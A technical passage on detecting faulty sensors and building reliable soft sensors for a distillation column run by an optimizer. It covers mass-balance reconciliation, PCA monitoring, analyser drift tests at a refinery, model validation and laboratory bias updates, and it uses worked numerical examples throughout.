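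| | First meter | Middle meter | Last meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, kg/h | 730 | 658 | 736 |
| Reconciled, kg/h | 708 | 708 | 708 |
| Adjustment in its own standard deviations | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The global statistic is 26.2, above the 5% limit of 5.99 for two balances. The middle meter has the largest adjustment, but the two good meters also exceed the usual limit of 1.96, because the faulty reading pulled the reconciled flow down by about 25 kg/h. Engineers should therefore remove only the worst meter and repeat the calculation. The remaining two meters give 733 kg/h and pass easily.

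Another remedy is to give extreme readings less influence. Chen and colleagues compared methods on simulated plant measurements with known errors added. Ordinary least squares was the most accurate when all the errors were random, but its results were significantly biased when a gross error exceeded 10 standard deviations. Tjoa and Biegler's method, which assumes that the errors in a small share of measurements come from a much wider distribution, was best for errors of 3 to 30 standard deviations. Above 30, a method based on the Lorentzian function, which gives extreme errors very little influence, was more effective.

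Large plants can offer many more checks. *Gross Error Detection in Chemical Plants and Refineries for On-Line Optimization* (Chen, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2003) describes a sulphuric acid process with 43 measured variables, 732 unmeasured ones and 761 equations. If the equations are independent and their parameters are known, 732 of them determine the unmeasured variables and the other 29 can check the measurements. Those checks may be unevenly distributed, so some instruments can still have none.

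Simple balances also require steady operation. An imbalance of 6 t/h for 5 minutes amounts to 0.5 tonnes, which could be extra liquid at the bottom of the column. The classical optimization procedure in *On-Line Optimization* waits for the plant to become steady and allows 90 minutes for it to settle after a move. A learned optimizer that writes setpoints every 5 minutes rarely leaves the column steady for that long. The example column has one balance and frequent moves, so an hourly balance that includes changes in liquid level is more useful as an alarm than as a source of corrected inputs.

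### Principal component monitoring

Many variables are not linked by a simple balance but normally move together. Principal component analysis finds these patterns in past data. It first scales each variable to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then finds the combination of variables that varies most, then the one that varies most among those at right angles to the first, and so on. The first few combinations, called components, usually capture most of the normal variation.

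Two statistics then describe each new set of readings. Write *tₐ* for its position along component *a* and λₐ for the normal variance along that component:

- *T*² = Σ *tₐ*²/λₐ, summed over the components kept. It measures how far the plant is from its average state along the normal patterns.
- Squared prediction error (SPE) = Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)², where *x̂* is the set of readings rebuilt from those components. It measures how badly the readings break the normal patterns.

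With only the feed and the pressure drop, which have a correlation of 0.9, the component along which they rise together has a variance of 1.9, and the one along which they move apart has a variance of 0.1. The software keeps only the first. For normally distributed data, the 5% limits are then about 3.8 for *T*² and 0.38 for SPE.

| Feed and pressure drop, in standard deviations from average | *T*² | SPE | Likely meaning |
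|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 and +1.2 | 1.3 | 0.02 | Normal operation |
| +3.0 and +3.0 | **9.5** | 0 | Unusually high throughput with consistent readings |
| +2.0 and 0 | 1.1 | **2.0** | One reading is wrong, or the process itself has changed |

A stuck pressure-drop transmitter could produce the last row after operators raise the feed. Neither value is extreme on its own, but the combination is. As with a single mass balance, the result doesn't identify the faulty instrument, because the feed and the pressure drop each contribute half of the SPE. Adding more variables usually helps identify it, though a large fault in one can still raise the contributions of others.

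A new optimizer can invalidate the model behind these statistics. When operators ran the column, extra feed usually raised the pressure drop. An optimizer that keeps the pressure drop at 27 kPa while the feed and reflux vary removes that correlation, and correct readings start to exceed the SPE limit. Engineers then need to retrain the model on data from the new operation, after checking that no readings in the data come from faulty instruments, because the retrained model would treat those faults as normal.

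### How feedback control hides a biased sensor

A control loop moves its valve until the reading equals the setpoint, so if the sensor has a bias, the true value settles at the setpoint minus the bias. For example, if the reflux setpoint is 80 t/h and the meter reads 5% high, the loop brings the reading to 80.0 t/h while the true flow is 76.2 t/h.

The reflux reading passes range, rate and flatline tests. It also agrees with its setpoint, a check operators often use to judge whether a loop is healthy. The signs of the error are that the valve is less open than usual at 80 t/h, the trays are warmer and more pentanes leave with the butane. A useful test therefore predicts the flow from the valve opening and the pressure drop across the valve, or compares the tray temperatures with their normal values at that reflux.

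If the meter instead sticks at 79.5 t/h, the loop has a permanent error of 0.5 t/h and keeps opening the valve to remove it, possibly until the valve is fully open. The true reflux rises a long way while the reading stays the same. An alarm that triggers when the valve keeps moving but the flow reading stays constant can catch this early.

The same masking occurs when MPC or a supervisory optimizer controls an analyser value. It is harder to detect in this case because results may arrive only every half hour, and the process can change for many reasons between them.

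### Analyser faults at the Naantali refinery

In *Fault tolerant control for a dearomatisation process* (2009), Sourander, Vermasvuori and colleagues tested a solution to this problem on a working unit at the Naantali refinery in Finland. The unit removes aromatic compounds from solvents. Its MPC controls the temperature at which the solvent starts to boil (the initial boiling point) and the temperature at which its vapour can ignite (the flashpoint). One online analyser measures the boiling point about every 40 minutes, and another the flashpoint about every 2 minutes. Slow drift in these analysers had been common, and operators found it very difficult to detect.

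The detection system checks the analyser against soft sensors, which estimate each property from other measurements. The team trained eight models with several techniques, including small neural networks and partial least squares, a regression method that compresses related inputs into a few combined variables. Each model used three to six inputs, mostly temperatures and pressures. The temperatures depended strongly on the type of feed, so the team included temperature differences between trays, which varied less with the feed. The training data covered just over four months and all the main products.

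The estimates were not very precise. For the best models, the root-mean-square error was 3.2 °C for the boiling point and 2.2 °C for the flashpoint. To find faults of similar size, the system added up the disagreement over time using a modified Page–Hinkley test. For each new analyser result, it updated a sum:

*U* (new) = max(0, *U* (old) + difference − usual difference − δ)

Here δ is the smallest fault that the test should detect, and the system declares a fault when *U* reaches a threshold. A similar sum detects faults in the other direction. Random disagreements tend to cancel, so the sum grows mainly when a disagreement lasts. If δ is 0.5 °C and the threshold is 5 °C, a constant extra difference of 1.5 °C adds 1.0 °C to the sum with each result, and the sum reaches the threshold after five results. That takes about 10 minutes for the flashpoint but more than three hours for the boiling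 point.

Two further rules reduced false alarms. The system reported a fault only when all the models for that analyser detected it, and it ignored detections for a set period after a change of feed type, when estimates and analyser results were hard to align in time. It also recalculated the usual difference once the plant had settled on the new feed. However, a fault that starts during a feed change goes unreported at first, and the recalculated difference may then include the fault's effect, leaving it undetected.

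During the plant trial in May 2007, the team added twelve artificial faults to the analyser values, nine gradual and three sudden, and the system detected all of them. In one case, the team raised the reported boiling point by 4.5 °C in four steps, and the system first indicated a fault 72 minutes after the start. In another, the team lowered the reported flashpoint by 0.1 °C every five minutes. The MPC raised the column temperature to hold the false reading near its setpoint, so the true flashpoint rose while the reported one hardly moved. The system detected this fault once the error had reached 2.3 °C, which took nearly two hours at that rate. The MPC then relied less on the suspect analyser.

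This is unusually good evidence because the faults passed through a real controller into a real process. But the test was small, and detecting all twelve faults is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent faults. The engineers also chose the faults and adjusted the detection thresholds by hand on site. Sourander and colleagues mention false detections but don't give their rate, which a plant needs to judge whether operators will keep trusting the alarms.

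### Using language models to choose the evidence

Every comparison between instruments depends on a suitable reference. Two variables may be closely correlated because they share a transmitter, because software calculates one from the other, or because a controller moves them together. An error in one can then appear in both. Instrument lists and process documents usually contain information about these connections, but numerical models can't use it directly in that form.

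Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, use a language model to extract it. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, the language model reads the available documents and describes each variable, including how the plant measures it and which variables could serve as independent references.
2. Another model converts each description into a fixed list of numbers that represents its meaning.
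3. A small numerical model uses these numbers to select references for each variable and estimate its value. It excludes the variable's own reading.
4. During operation, the software compares the reading with the estimate. It subtracts the typical disagreement among the other variables, so that a real change across the process doesn't look like a sensor fault.
5. If the remaining disagreement is larger than in 95% of the clean calibration data, the software moves the reading towards the estimate.

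The language model doesn't run during operation and never receives live readings. This keeps the online part fast, at less than 0.1 milliseconds a step, and lets engineers review the descriptions before the plant uses them.

Zong and colleagues tested the method offline on data from a steel plant's ladle heating, a thickener for mining waste, and a public simulator of penicillin production. They combined it with eight prediction models on each dataset. It reduced the average prediction error by 30.7% on the original test data and by 80.3% on data with added measurement errors. No controller acted on the corrected readings, so these results don't show how the method behaves in closed loop, where a wrong correction could change a setpoint and, in turn, the measurements the method uses as references.

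The improvement also varied between processes. On the original thickener data, it ranged from 2% to 21%. To measure how much the language model contributed, the team assigned its descriptions to the wrong variables and ran the method again. The table gives the prediction errors of one model on the data with added faults, in each dataset's own units.

| Input to the prediction model | Penicillin simulator | Thickener |
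|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected readings | 3.28 | 0.0060 |
| Corrected, with descriptions on the wrong variables | 2.64 | 0.0020 |
| Corrected, with references chosen by correlation | 1.82 | 0.0019 |
| Corrected, full method | 0.93 | 0.0012 |

The correct descriptions account for most of the improvement for penicillin. For the thickener, which has only five input variables, wrong descriptions still give more than 80% of the improvement, so most of it comes from the numerical correction.

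The added errors included bias, drift, wrong scaling, spikes, missing values and a shift in all the variables at once, but not a signal frozen at an ordinary value, so the tests don't cover the example transmitter stuck at 22.0 kPa. When the team shifted 22 penicillin variables together, the method left the volume reading it was monitoring unchanged, as it is meant to when the process itself changes. It could also leave a wrong reading unchanged if a single fault, such as an error in a shared input card, shifted many readings at once.

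Zong and colleagues say the main limit is the accuracy of the documents. If a drawing shows two transmitters on separate sensing lines but maintenance staff have since connected them to the same line, the method could accept each as independent evidence for the other. An engineer has to check such connections in the plant before relying on the selected references.

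## Building a soft sensor that an optimizer can act on

The example soft sensor calculates the pentanes in the butane from a tray temperature, the reflux-to-feed ratio and the feed rate. The estimate can be wrong even when all three readings are correct, because the formula comes from a limited set of past data. To build the formula, an engineer chooses the inputs, pairs them with laboratory samples, fits a model and tests it on a later period. If an optimizer will act on the estimate, the engineer also has to find out how the model behaves at operating points outside the past data.

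### Choosing the inputs

A refinery unit records far more signals than a soft sensor needs. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2021) covers two units at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. The first had a depropanizer, a column that separates three-carbon hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The column had eleven candidate inputs, and the refinery's existing soft sensor used three of them: the pressure and temperature at the bottom of the column, and the reboiler heat per unit of feed. The second unit treats gasoil with hydrogen and records about 1,000 variables. The team asked operators and plant management which ones mattered and kept 30. The team's new linear models improved on the existing sensors by up to 19%.

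Physical knowledge can also improve an input before it enters the model. A tray's boiling temperature depends on pressure as well as composition, so refineries often convert it to a pressure-compensated temperature (PCT):

1/PCT = (*R*/*H*) ln(*P*/*P*ref) + 1/*T*

Here *T* is the measured temperature in kelvin, *P* the absolute pressure, *P*ref a reference pressure, *R* the gas constant and *H* the heat of vaporization. If the pressure rises by 4% at constant composition, a tray at 50 °C and 5.0 bar with a heat of vaporization of 20 kJ/mol warms by about 1.7 °C. A soft sensor that adds 0.10 mol% of pentanes per degree would read 0.17 mol% too high, which is most of the example optimizer's back-off. The correction removes this error but makes the estimate depend on one more instrument. The invented column runs at constant pressure, so its soft sensor omits the correction.

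### Pairing inputs with laboratory samples

Each training example pairs one laboratory result with the input values that correspond to it. Suppose a technician on the example column draws a sample at 06:00. If the butane spends 15 minutes in the vessel between the condenser and the sampling point, the matching inputs are from about 05:45, not from 10:00, when the result arrives.

Averaging readings over short intervals reduces the noise in the inputs. *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors*, a follow-up study of the gasoil unit by Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, averaged the one-minute readings over half-hour intervals and matched each laboratory result to its interval. Two years of operation gave 27,324 sets of inputs but only 621 laboratory results, so about 98% of the intervals had no laboratory result to learn from. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024),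 a survey, calls this shortage the main challenge in building soft sensors. It suggests generating artificial samples or using semi-supervised learning, which also learns from the inputs that have no laboratory result, but neither method adds a new measurement of the product.

Laboratory measurements also contain errors. In Chemical Processing's *Soft sensors win hard jobs* (2006), a control engineer at a German polymer plant estimated that 95% of the bias in the plant's laboratory analyses came from how people took, moved and analysed the samples, and only 5% from the chromatograph. One cause was residue left in the sample port from the previous product. Drawing and analysing some samples in duplicate shows the size of the random part of the laboratory error. If the soft sensor and the laboratory typically differ by 0.094 mol% and the laboratory's random error is 0.05 mol%, the soft sensor's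 error is about √(0.094² − 0.05²) = 0.08 mol%.

### Choosing a model

A *first-principles* model calculates composition from the physics of boiling and flow. It can remain valid at new operating points, but it needs quantities that the plant may not measure. Mojto and colleagues ruled it out for the depropanizer because the feed contains nine hydrocarbons and the plant data couldn't determine them all. Most plants therefore fit a model to data. Linear models, including partial least squares, are easy to inspect and maintain. Several local linear models, each covering part of the operating range, can together follow a curve, and a neural network can fit more complicated shapes with enough data.

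The gasoil study compared these options on one dataset. The target was the temperature at which 95% of the product has boiled off. The team randomly assigned 311 laboratory results to the training set and 310 to the test set. The refinery kept the real units confidential, so the root-mean-square errors below are on a scale where 0 to 1 covers the range of the data.

| Model | Inputs | Training error | Test error |
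|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 31 | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| Six principal components | 35 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Neural network | 35 | 0.077 | 0.105 |
| Refinery's existing linear sensor | 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| LASSO, a linear method that drops weak inputs | 13 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Linear model with two selected inputs | 2 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Two local linear models | 2 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The least-squares model with 31 inputs and the neural network fitted the training data best, but the least-squares model did worst on new samples because it had fitted noise. A single pressure-compensated temperature, which the refinery already used, came within 8% of the best model. With 310 test samples, chance moves each error by about 4%, so the order of the last few rows is uncertain. The neural network had no hidden layer, which makes it little more than a linear model with a nonlinearity, so its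 result is weak evidence about larger networks.

Local models can cause problems for control because the estimate can jump when the soft sensor switches from one model to another, even though nothing in the plant has changed. On the example column, a jump of 0.1 mol% would equal half of the optimizer's back-off. Mojto and colleagues warn that such jumps can make a controller unstable. Forcing the two local models to give the same estimate at the boundary raised the test error from 0.092 to 0.133. When the team also used the software to set where the data were divided, the error fell to 0.098.

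### Testing on a later period

Splitting samples randomly into training and test sets makes the test too easy. Samples taken a day apart often share the same feedstock, fouling and instrument errors, so the model can be tested on nearly the same conditions it was trained on. The gasoil results above have this weakness. In *Inferential control with the aid of modified QPLS-based soft sensor*, Tian, Tu and colleagues (2010) estimated the temperature at which diesel solidifies. They had 720 laboratory results, normally two hours apart, and held out every fifth one, so their test has the same weakness. On the held-out samples, linear partial least squares had a root-mean-square error of 1.21 °C, and their nonlinear version had 1.04 °C.

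Tian and colleagues then ran the curved version on the refinery's DCS, where its error was 0.98 °C. This is better evidence because the model was estimating results that didn't exist when the team built it. A controller using the estimate held the product steadier than the old tray temperature control and followed a setpoint change from −7.5 to −6 °C. That change was only about 1.5 times the soft sensor's typical error, so the estimate alone can't show precisely where the product settled.

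For the example column, an engineer with a year of data could fit models on the first eight months, choose between them on the next two, and use the last two once, for the final test. Keeping the data in time order matters most when conditions change during the period. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,200 batches from five years of production at Merck, during which a raw-material supplier moved to another site. The last 30% of the batches reflect the move. A random split would put some of them into training, and the test would no longer measure how the model performs after a change that was absent from its training data.

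A soft sensor can have a small average error and still respond slowly when the process changes. *Semi-supervised Learning for Data-driven Soft-sensing of Biological and Chemical Processes* (2021) trained a soft sensor on steady-state data and found that its predictions didn't match the process while it was changing, which the root-mean-square error hadn't revealed. An optimizer that moves setpoints every 5 minutes keeps the process changing much of the time. Engineers can check for a slow response by taking extra samples in the hours after a deliberate setpoint change.

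The final test results should include the average error, its spread, and the spread close to the limit, where the optimizer will operate. Suppose the example sensor has no bias and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08 mol%. The true value then exceeds 1.0 mol% about 0.6% of the time when the estimate is 0.8 mol%, and about 11% of the time when it is 0.9 mol%. The optimizer would therefore need a better soft sensor before it could move its target to 0.9 mol%. Even the 0.6% figure is too low, because optimizers tend to select operating points that look better than they are due to sensor error, as a later section explains.

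### Inputs that always moved together

All of these tests use data from the old way of running the plant. A model can pass them and still fail as soon as an optimizer acts on it, because the optimizer changes which combinations of inputs occur.

Suppose that, at constant feed, pentanes in the example column actually rise by 0.10 mol% for each degree that the tray warms and fall by 0.05 mol% for each 0.01 added to the reflux-to-feed ratio. Before the optimizer, operators added 0.01 to the ratio for every degree of warming. In the data, pentanes therefore rise by a net 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 mol% per degree.

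The model has gains of *a* per degree and *b* per 0.01 of ratio. Any pair that satisfies *a* + *b* = 0.05 fits these data equally well. The measured inputs have a correlation of 0.98, but they differ only by measurement noise, which doesn't help separate the two effects. If the noise is equally large in both inputs, least squares and partial least squares both divide the rise evenly and give *a* = *b* = 0.025. The gain for reflux then has the wrong sign, so the model predicts that more reflux makes the butane less pure.

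The next table compares this model with the true column, starting from 0.8 mol%. The table's last column shows a second model, in which the engineer required *b* to be zero or negative.

| Change in tray temperature and ratio | True pentanes, mol% | Fitted model | Model with sign limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 °C and +0.04 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −4 °C and −0.04 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 °C and −0.04 | **1.0** | **0.7** | **0.8** |

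The first two rows follow the operators' rule, and both models are right. The last row cuts reflux and steam together. This keeps the tray at the same temperature, saves energy and lowers the pressure drop, which makes room for more feed, so an optimizer could be expected to try it. The true pentanes rise to the limit of 1.0 mol%, but the fitted model's estimate falls to 0.7 mol%. Because the estimate indicates a purer product at a lower cost, the optimizer is likely to cut reflux further. The next laboratory result that could reveal the error may be up to 16 hours away.

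Neither more data from the same operators nor a larger neural network would help, because the records don't contain the missing information. The problem also arises when a control loop made the past moves, since a loop links its inputs even more strictly than people do.

A related failure occurs when the plant moves to a new operating range. In the multi-model study's simulations, Mojto and colleagues trained models in one operating regime and tested them in another, using 100 different datasets. The neural network did worst, and the plain linear model was among the best. Operators at the refinery had had good experience with the one-input gasoil sensor until operating conditions and feedstock changed, after which its estimates differed significantly from the laboratory's. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) also lists poor transfer between operating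 regimes as a main limitation of virtual sensing, another name for soft sensing.

### Getting the missing information

The most direct remedy is a step test, in which engineers change one input while holding the others constant. On the example column, they could raise the reflux ratio by 0.02 and add enough steam to keep the tray temperature constant. This makes the product purer, so it stays on specification, but it also raises the pressure drop, so they should reduce the feed first. The pentanes should fall by 0.10 mol%. With a laboratory error of 0.05 mol%, the difference between one sample before and one after has a standard deviation of 0.07 mol%, which is too large for a clear answer. Averaging four samples at each level reduces it to 0.035 mol%. The expected change is 2.8 times that, which is enough to determine the sign of the gain and roughly estimate its size. At the normal rate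 of two samples a day, the test would take four days, so the laboratory needs to analyse extra samples.

Engineers can also make the data more informative by varying the setpoints while the control loops are running. In a heating-furnace example, *Causality-Informed Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2023) collected 2,000 data points while moving one setpoint between 360 and 366 °C and another between 1.5% and 2.5%. The loops still react to disturbances, however, so the inputs remain correlated with past disturbances, and the fitting method has to account for this.

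The sign limit in the table is an easier protection to implement. Vendors were already offering it by 2006. In that year's Chemical Processing article, Paul Turner of Aspen Technology described models that always match the true direction of the process and estimated that 300 to 500 were running worldwide. In the last row of the table, the limited model no longer predicts a benefit from cutting reflux, but its estimate stays at 0.8 mol% while the true value reaches 1.0. The sign must also be right everywhere the limit applies. Once the example column starts to flood, more reflux makes the separation worse, so the limit is only valid below flooding.

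Choosing inputs for a physical reason helps in a similar way. The second input the software selected for the gasoil sensor was the opening of a valve on the reboiler's heating supply. This choice is reasonable because more heat changes the product, but the opening also depends on the pressure of the heating fluid, wear in the valve and whatever loop or operator moves it. If an optimizer takes over that valve, the relation between the opening and the product in the old data may no longer hold.

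A simulator can supply data for combinations of operating conditions that the plant has never tried. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) argues that soft sensors built only from historical data extrapolate poorly. It combined reinforcement learning with a dynamic simulator based on physical laws, and the resulting estimates agreed with measurements from a real plant. Errors in the simulator carry over into the estimates, so a step test is still worthwhile for the gains that matter most.

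### Prediction intervals

A soft sensor can report a range as well as a single number. It is *calibrated* if its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, and likewise for every other level. An inaccurate sensor can still be well calibrated if its intervals are wide enough.

Several methods produce such ranges. A *Gaussian process* assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and its interval widens as the inputs move away from the training data. How fast it widens depends on the measure of similarity that the engineer chose. An *ensemble* consists of several models trained from different starting points, and uses the spread of their estimates. *Conformal prediction* works with any model and measures its errors on data kept out of training, a procedure that *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes for industrial monitoring. For the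 example sensor it could go as follows:

1. Fit the model, then set aside 199 later laboratory results, about 100 days' worth.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error for each one and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% interval, take the error in position 0.9 × (199 + 1) = 180. Suppose it is 0.15 mol%.
4. Report every new estimate as plus or minus that amount, for example 0.80 ± 0.15 mol%.

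The interval is for the next laboratory result, so it includes the laboratory's random error. An optimizer can compare the interval's upper end, here 0.95 mol%, with the limit. Gao and colleagues similarly check whether the whole interval lies within the control limits before the plant commits to a combination of raw materials.

The 90% is an average over all conditions. If the interval contains the result 95% of the time in ordinary operation but only 45% in the tenth of cases nearest the limit, the average is still 90%. *PRecover 1.0* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to a problem outside process control, points out this limitation and reports that some of its 90% intervals covered slightly less than 90%. The guarantee also requires new data to come from the same conditions as the 199 results. An optimizer that changes the operation breaks this requirement.

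In *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler*, Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026) object to setting laboratory results aside when they are so scarce. Their method trains an extra neural network that turns random noise, step by step, into many plausible sets of parameters for the soft sensor. Each set gives its own estimate, and together the estimates form the interval. The team tested the method on carbon monoxide in a working ammonia plant, using 26 inputs, with the first 80% of the data for training and the last 20% for testing. A second test used simulated penicillin production, where the training batches ran under manual or open-loop operation and the test batches ran under closed-loop control by a soft sensor. This change closely resembles the one that a new optimizer brings.

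The table gives the average gap between stated and actual coverage, in percentage points. Dropout switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble, and Langevin sampling collects parameter sets by adding noise to the training steps.

| Method | Ammonia plant | Simulated penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Dropout | 10.6 | 14.2 |
| Langevin sampling | 2.0 | 20.4 |
| Diffusion sampler | 0.8 | 4.3 |

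The diffusion sampler did best in both tests and was slightly more accurate than the ensemble. But its gap was five times as large for penicillin, and Langevin sampling fell from second place to last. The two tests used different processes and models, so the change of operation is only one possible reason for these differences. Still, the results show that good calibration on one task doesn't reliably carry over to another. Ma and colleagues gave none of the methods a conformal correction, so an ordinary ensemble with one might do as well as the diffusion sampler, if the plant can set aside enough laboratory results for the correction.

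Some published intervals measure how much a model's answers vary between runs, not how far they may be from the true value. In *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a large language model estimate the melt flow of polypropylene from 20 examples written out as text. They ran each test sample ten times and built an interval from the ten answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a very narrow interval.

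All of these methods fail in much the same way on the example column, because its two inputs are linked. After the optimizer cuts the reflux at constant temperature, the conformal interval is 0.70 ± 0.15 mol%, well below the true value of 1.0 mol%. An ensemble doesn't help if its members all learned from the same records and divided the effect between the two inputs in the same way, because their predictions then agree. The engineer needs a separate test of whether the inputs resemble the training data.

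### Testing the validity domain

The validity domain is the range and combinations of inputs for which the soft sensor has been shown to work. As in principal component monitoring, a combination can be abnormal even if no single value is. Suppose the tray temperature and the ratio have standard deviations of 2 °C and 0.02. A ratio 0.04 below average is then only two standard deviations from its mean, but it has never occurred with the tray at its average temperature.

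The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a combination is. Its square is

*D*² = (*m* − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*m* − μ),

where *m* is the current set of inputs, μ their average in the training data and *S* their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. For two inputs expressed in standard deviations from their averages, *z*₁ and *z*₂, with correlation ρ, this becomes

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²)/(1 − ρ²).

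Two moves in the earlier table lower the ratio by 0.04. With ρ = 0.98, the move that also cools the tray by 4 °C puts both inputs at −2 and gives a *D*² of 4.0. The move that leaves the temperature unchanged puts the inputs at 0 and −2 and gives a *D*² of 101. For normally distributed inputs, 99% of the training data have a *D*² below 9.2, so the test accepts the first move and rejects the second.

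Mojto and colleagues instead use this distance to remove outliers before fitting. That step matters here too, because a few bad readings in the training data enlarge *S* and make strange combinations look normal. One of their methods, the minimum covariance determinant, avoids this by calculating *S* from the most compact subset of the data. The engineer should also calculate μ and *S* only from periods that have matching laboratory results, because nobody has checked the soft sensor at combinations that appear in the historian but never in a laboratory sample.

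If the plant has two separate operating regimes, a single average may fall between them, where the plant never runs. Measuring the distance to each regime, or to the nearest training samples, then works better. To set the threshold without assuming normal distributions, the engineer can use a conformal *p*-value, which compares a new point's distance with those of past points in a calibration set. If the new distance is larger than all 199 calibration distances, the *p*-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

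The engineer can also add the distance to the optimizer as a constraint, such as *D*² ≤ 9.2, so that it doesn't choose setpoints outside the domain. This sacrifices some profit at first because it keeps the optimizer close to how operators ran the plant in the past. Each step test with laboratory samples adds new combinations of inputs to the data, and the engineer can widen the domain after refitting the model. The distance check can't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as a damaged tray or a new component in the feed.

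### Faults that spread through shared instruments

A soft sensor passes on the errors of its inputs. Suppose step tests have corrected the example sensor's gains to 0.10 mol% per degree and −0.05 mol% per 0.01 of ratio. If the tray thermometer reads 2 °C low, the estimate is 0.20 mol% too low, and the optimizer holds the true butane content at 1.0 mol% while the estimate is 0.8 mol%. The reflux meter from the previous section, which showed 80.0 t/h when the true flow was 76.2 t/h, causes nearly the same error. At a feed of 100 t/h, it raises the calculated ratio by 0.038 and lowers the estimate by 0.19 mol%. Either fault uses up almost all of the back-off, even though every input has good status. The feed measurement enters the model twice, once in the ratio and once as the feed rate, so the effect of its errors is harder to predict by eye.

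A second estimate only helps if it uses different instruments. Suppose an engineer builds another soft sensor from the same tray thermometer and the steam flow. When the thermometer reads low, both estimates fall, so the difference between them stays small and the comparison passes. An estimate based on a thermometer two trays away would not change, and the difference would reveal the fault. Shared inputs can also lead staff to suspect the wrong instrument. The system at Naantali reported an analyser fault when all its models disagreed with the analyser, but if those models share a failed temperature reading, they can all be wrong while the analyser is right.

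Input lists don't always show when two estimates share an instrument, so engineers should trace each estimate back to its physical instruments and count one as an independent check on the other only if they have no instruments in common.

The same applies to the data used to measure a soft sensor's error. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) combines several biased sensors into one estimate with conformal intervals. Coverage came close to the intended level when the intervals were calibrated with true values, but fell short on some datasets when a bias-corrected sensor reading was used instead. An engineer who calibrates the pentane estimate against an online analyser instead of laboratory results risks the same shortfall.

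Laboratory results are the strongest check on the estimate because they share no plant instrument with it. They are not fully independent, however, because the model was trained on them. If laboratory results have been 0.1 mol% low since before the training data began, the estimate will be low by the same amount, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

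## Correcting and checking estimates with late laboratory results

A laboratory result for the example column arrives more than 4 hours after the butane it describes left the column, and several people have handled the sample in that time. The result can still correct the soft sensor if the software compares it with the estimate for that same butane and allows for errors in sampling and analysis.

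### From the sampling point to the database

Each step in sampling, analysis and reporting can introduce an error. On the example column, a technician draws samples at 06:00 and 18:00. The technician flushes the sampling line and fills a steel cylinder, because butane is liquid only under pressure, then labels the cylinder and takes it to the laboratory. An analyst runs the chromatograph and enters the result in the laboratory information management system (LIMS), which sends it to the optimizer at 10:00 or 22:00.

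| Step | Possible error | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the time | The LIMS stores 06:00, but the technician drew the sample at 06:40 | The software compares the result with the wrong estimate | A switch on the sampling valve that logs the time |
| Flushing | Old butane stays in the line | The result describes an earlier product | Flushing several times the line's volume |
| Filling | The cylinder leaks vapour | Butane escapes faster than pentanes, so the result is too high | A leak check |
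| Labelling | Someone swaps two cylinders | The result belongs to another stream or time | A printed label that the laboratory scans |
| Analysis | The chromatograph is out of calibration | All results are too high or too low | Regular analysis of a sample of known composition |
| Entry | The analyst types 0.12 instead of 1.2 | The product looks very pure | Automatic transfer from the chromatograph |

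A line 10 metres long with a 10 mm bore holds 0.8 litres, so a technician who flushes half a litre fills the cylinder with old butane.

According to King, in *Practical Process Control Part 22*, many systems record the scheduled sample time instead of the actual one. This does little harm when an engineer fits a model to hundreds of results, because the timing errors largely average out, but it matters much more when a single result corrects a running soft sensor. King points to pharmaceutical plants, where a switch at the sampling point logs the time and a printer produces a scannable label.

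Even a careful laboratory gets slightly different answers from the same product. Two analyses of one sample, by the same analyst on the same equipment, should differ by more than the test method's *repeatability* only 5% of the time. Repeatability is about 2.8 times the standard deviation of a single analysis, so if the example chromatograph has a standard deviation of 0.03 mol%, its repeatability is 0.08 mol%. Sampling adds variation, say with a standard deviation of 0.04 mol%, which brings the total to √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 mol%, the laboratory error in the previous section. Rockwell Automation's *Lab Bias Tab*, from the manual of a soft sensor product, recommends measuring this total directly by having different operators draw several samples and different technicians analyse them.

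Comparing an instrument with the laboratory also assumes that the laboratory is stable. The ASTM (2021) guide to checking process analysers requires both the analyser and the laboratory to be in statistical control, meaning that only ordinary random variation affects them.

### The bias update

The usual way to use a laboratory result is to shift the soft sensor's output by part of the difference between them:

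new bias = old bias + α × (laboratory result − corrected estimate at the time of sampling)

The corrected estimate is the model's output plus the bias, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the example soft sensor starts to read 0.4 mol% low just after Monday's 06:00 sample, because of a fault described in the next section. The optimizer keeps the corrected estimate at 0.8 mol%, so the true value settles at 1.2 mol%. With α = 0.5 and no random errors, the correction goes as follows.

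| Time | Event | Bias, mol% | True pentanes after settling, mol% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00 | The technician draws a sample, then the fault starts | 0 | 1.2 |
| Monday 10:00 | The 06:00 result arrives and looks normal | 0 | 1.2 |
| Monday 18:00 | The technician draws the next sample | 0 | 1.2 |
| Monday 22:00 | The result is 1.2, against an estimate of 0.8 | +0.20 | 1.0 |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The result is 1.0, against an estimate of 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.9 |
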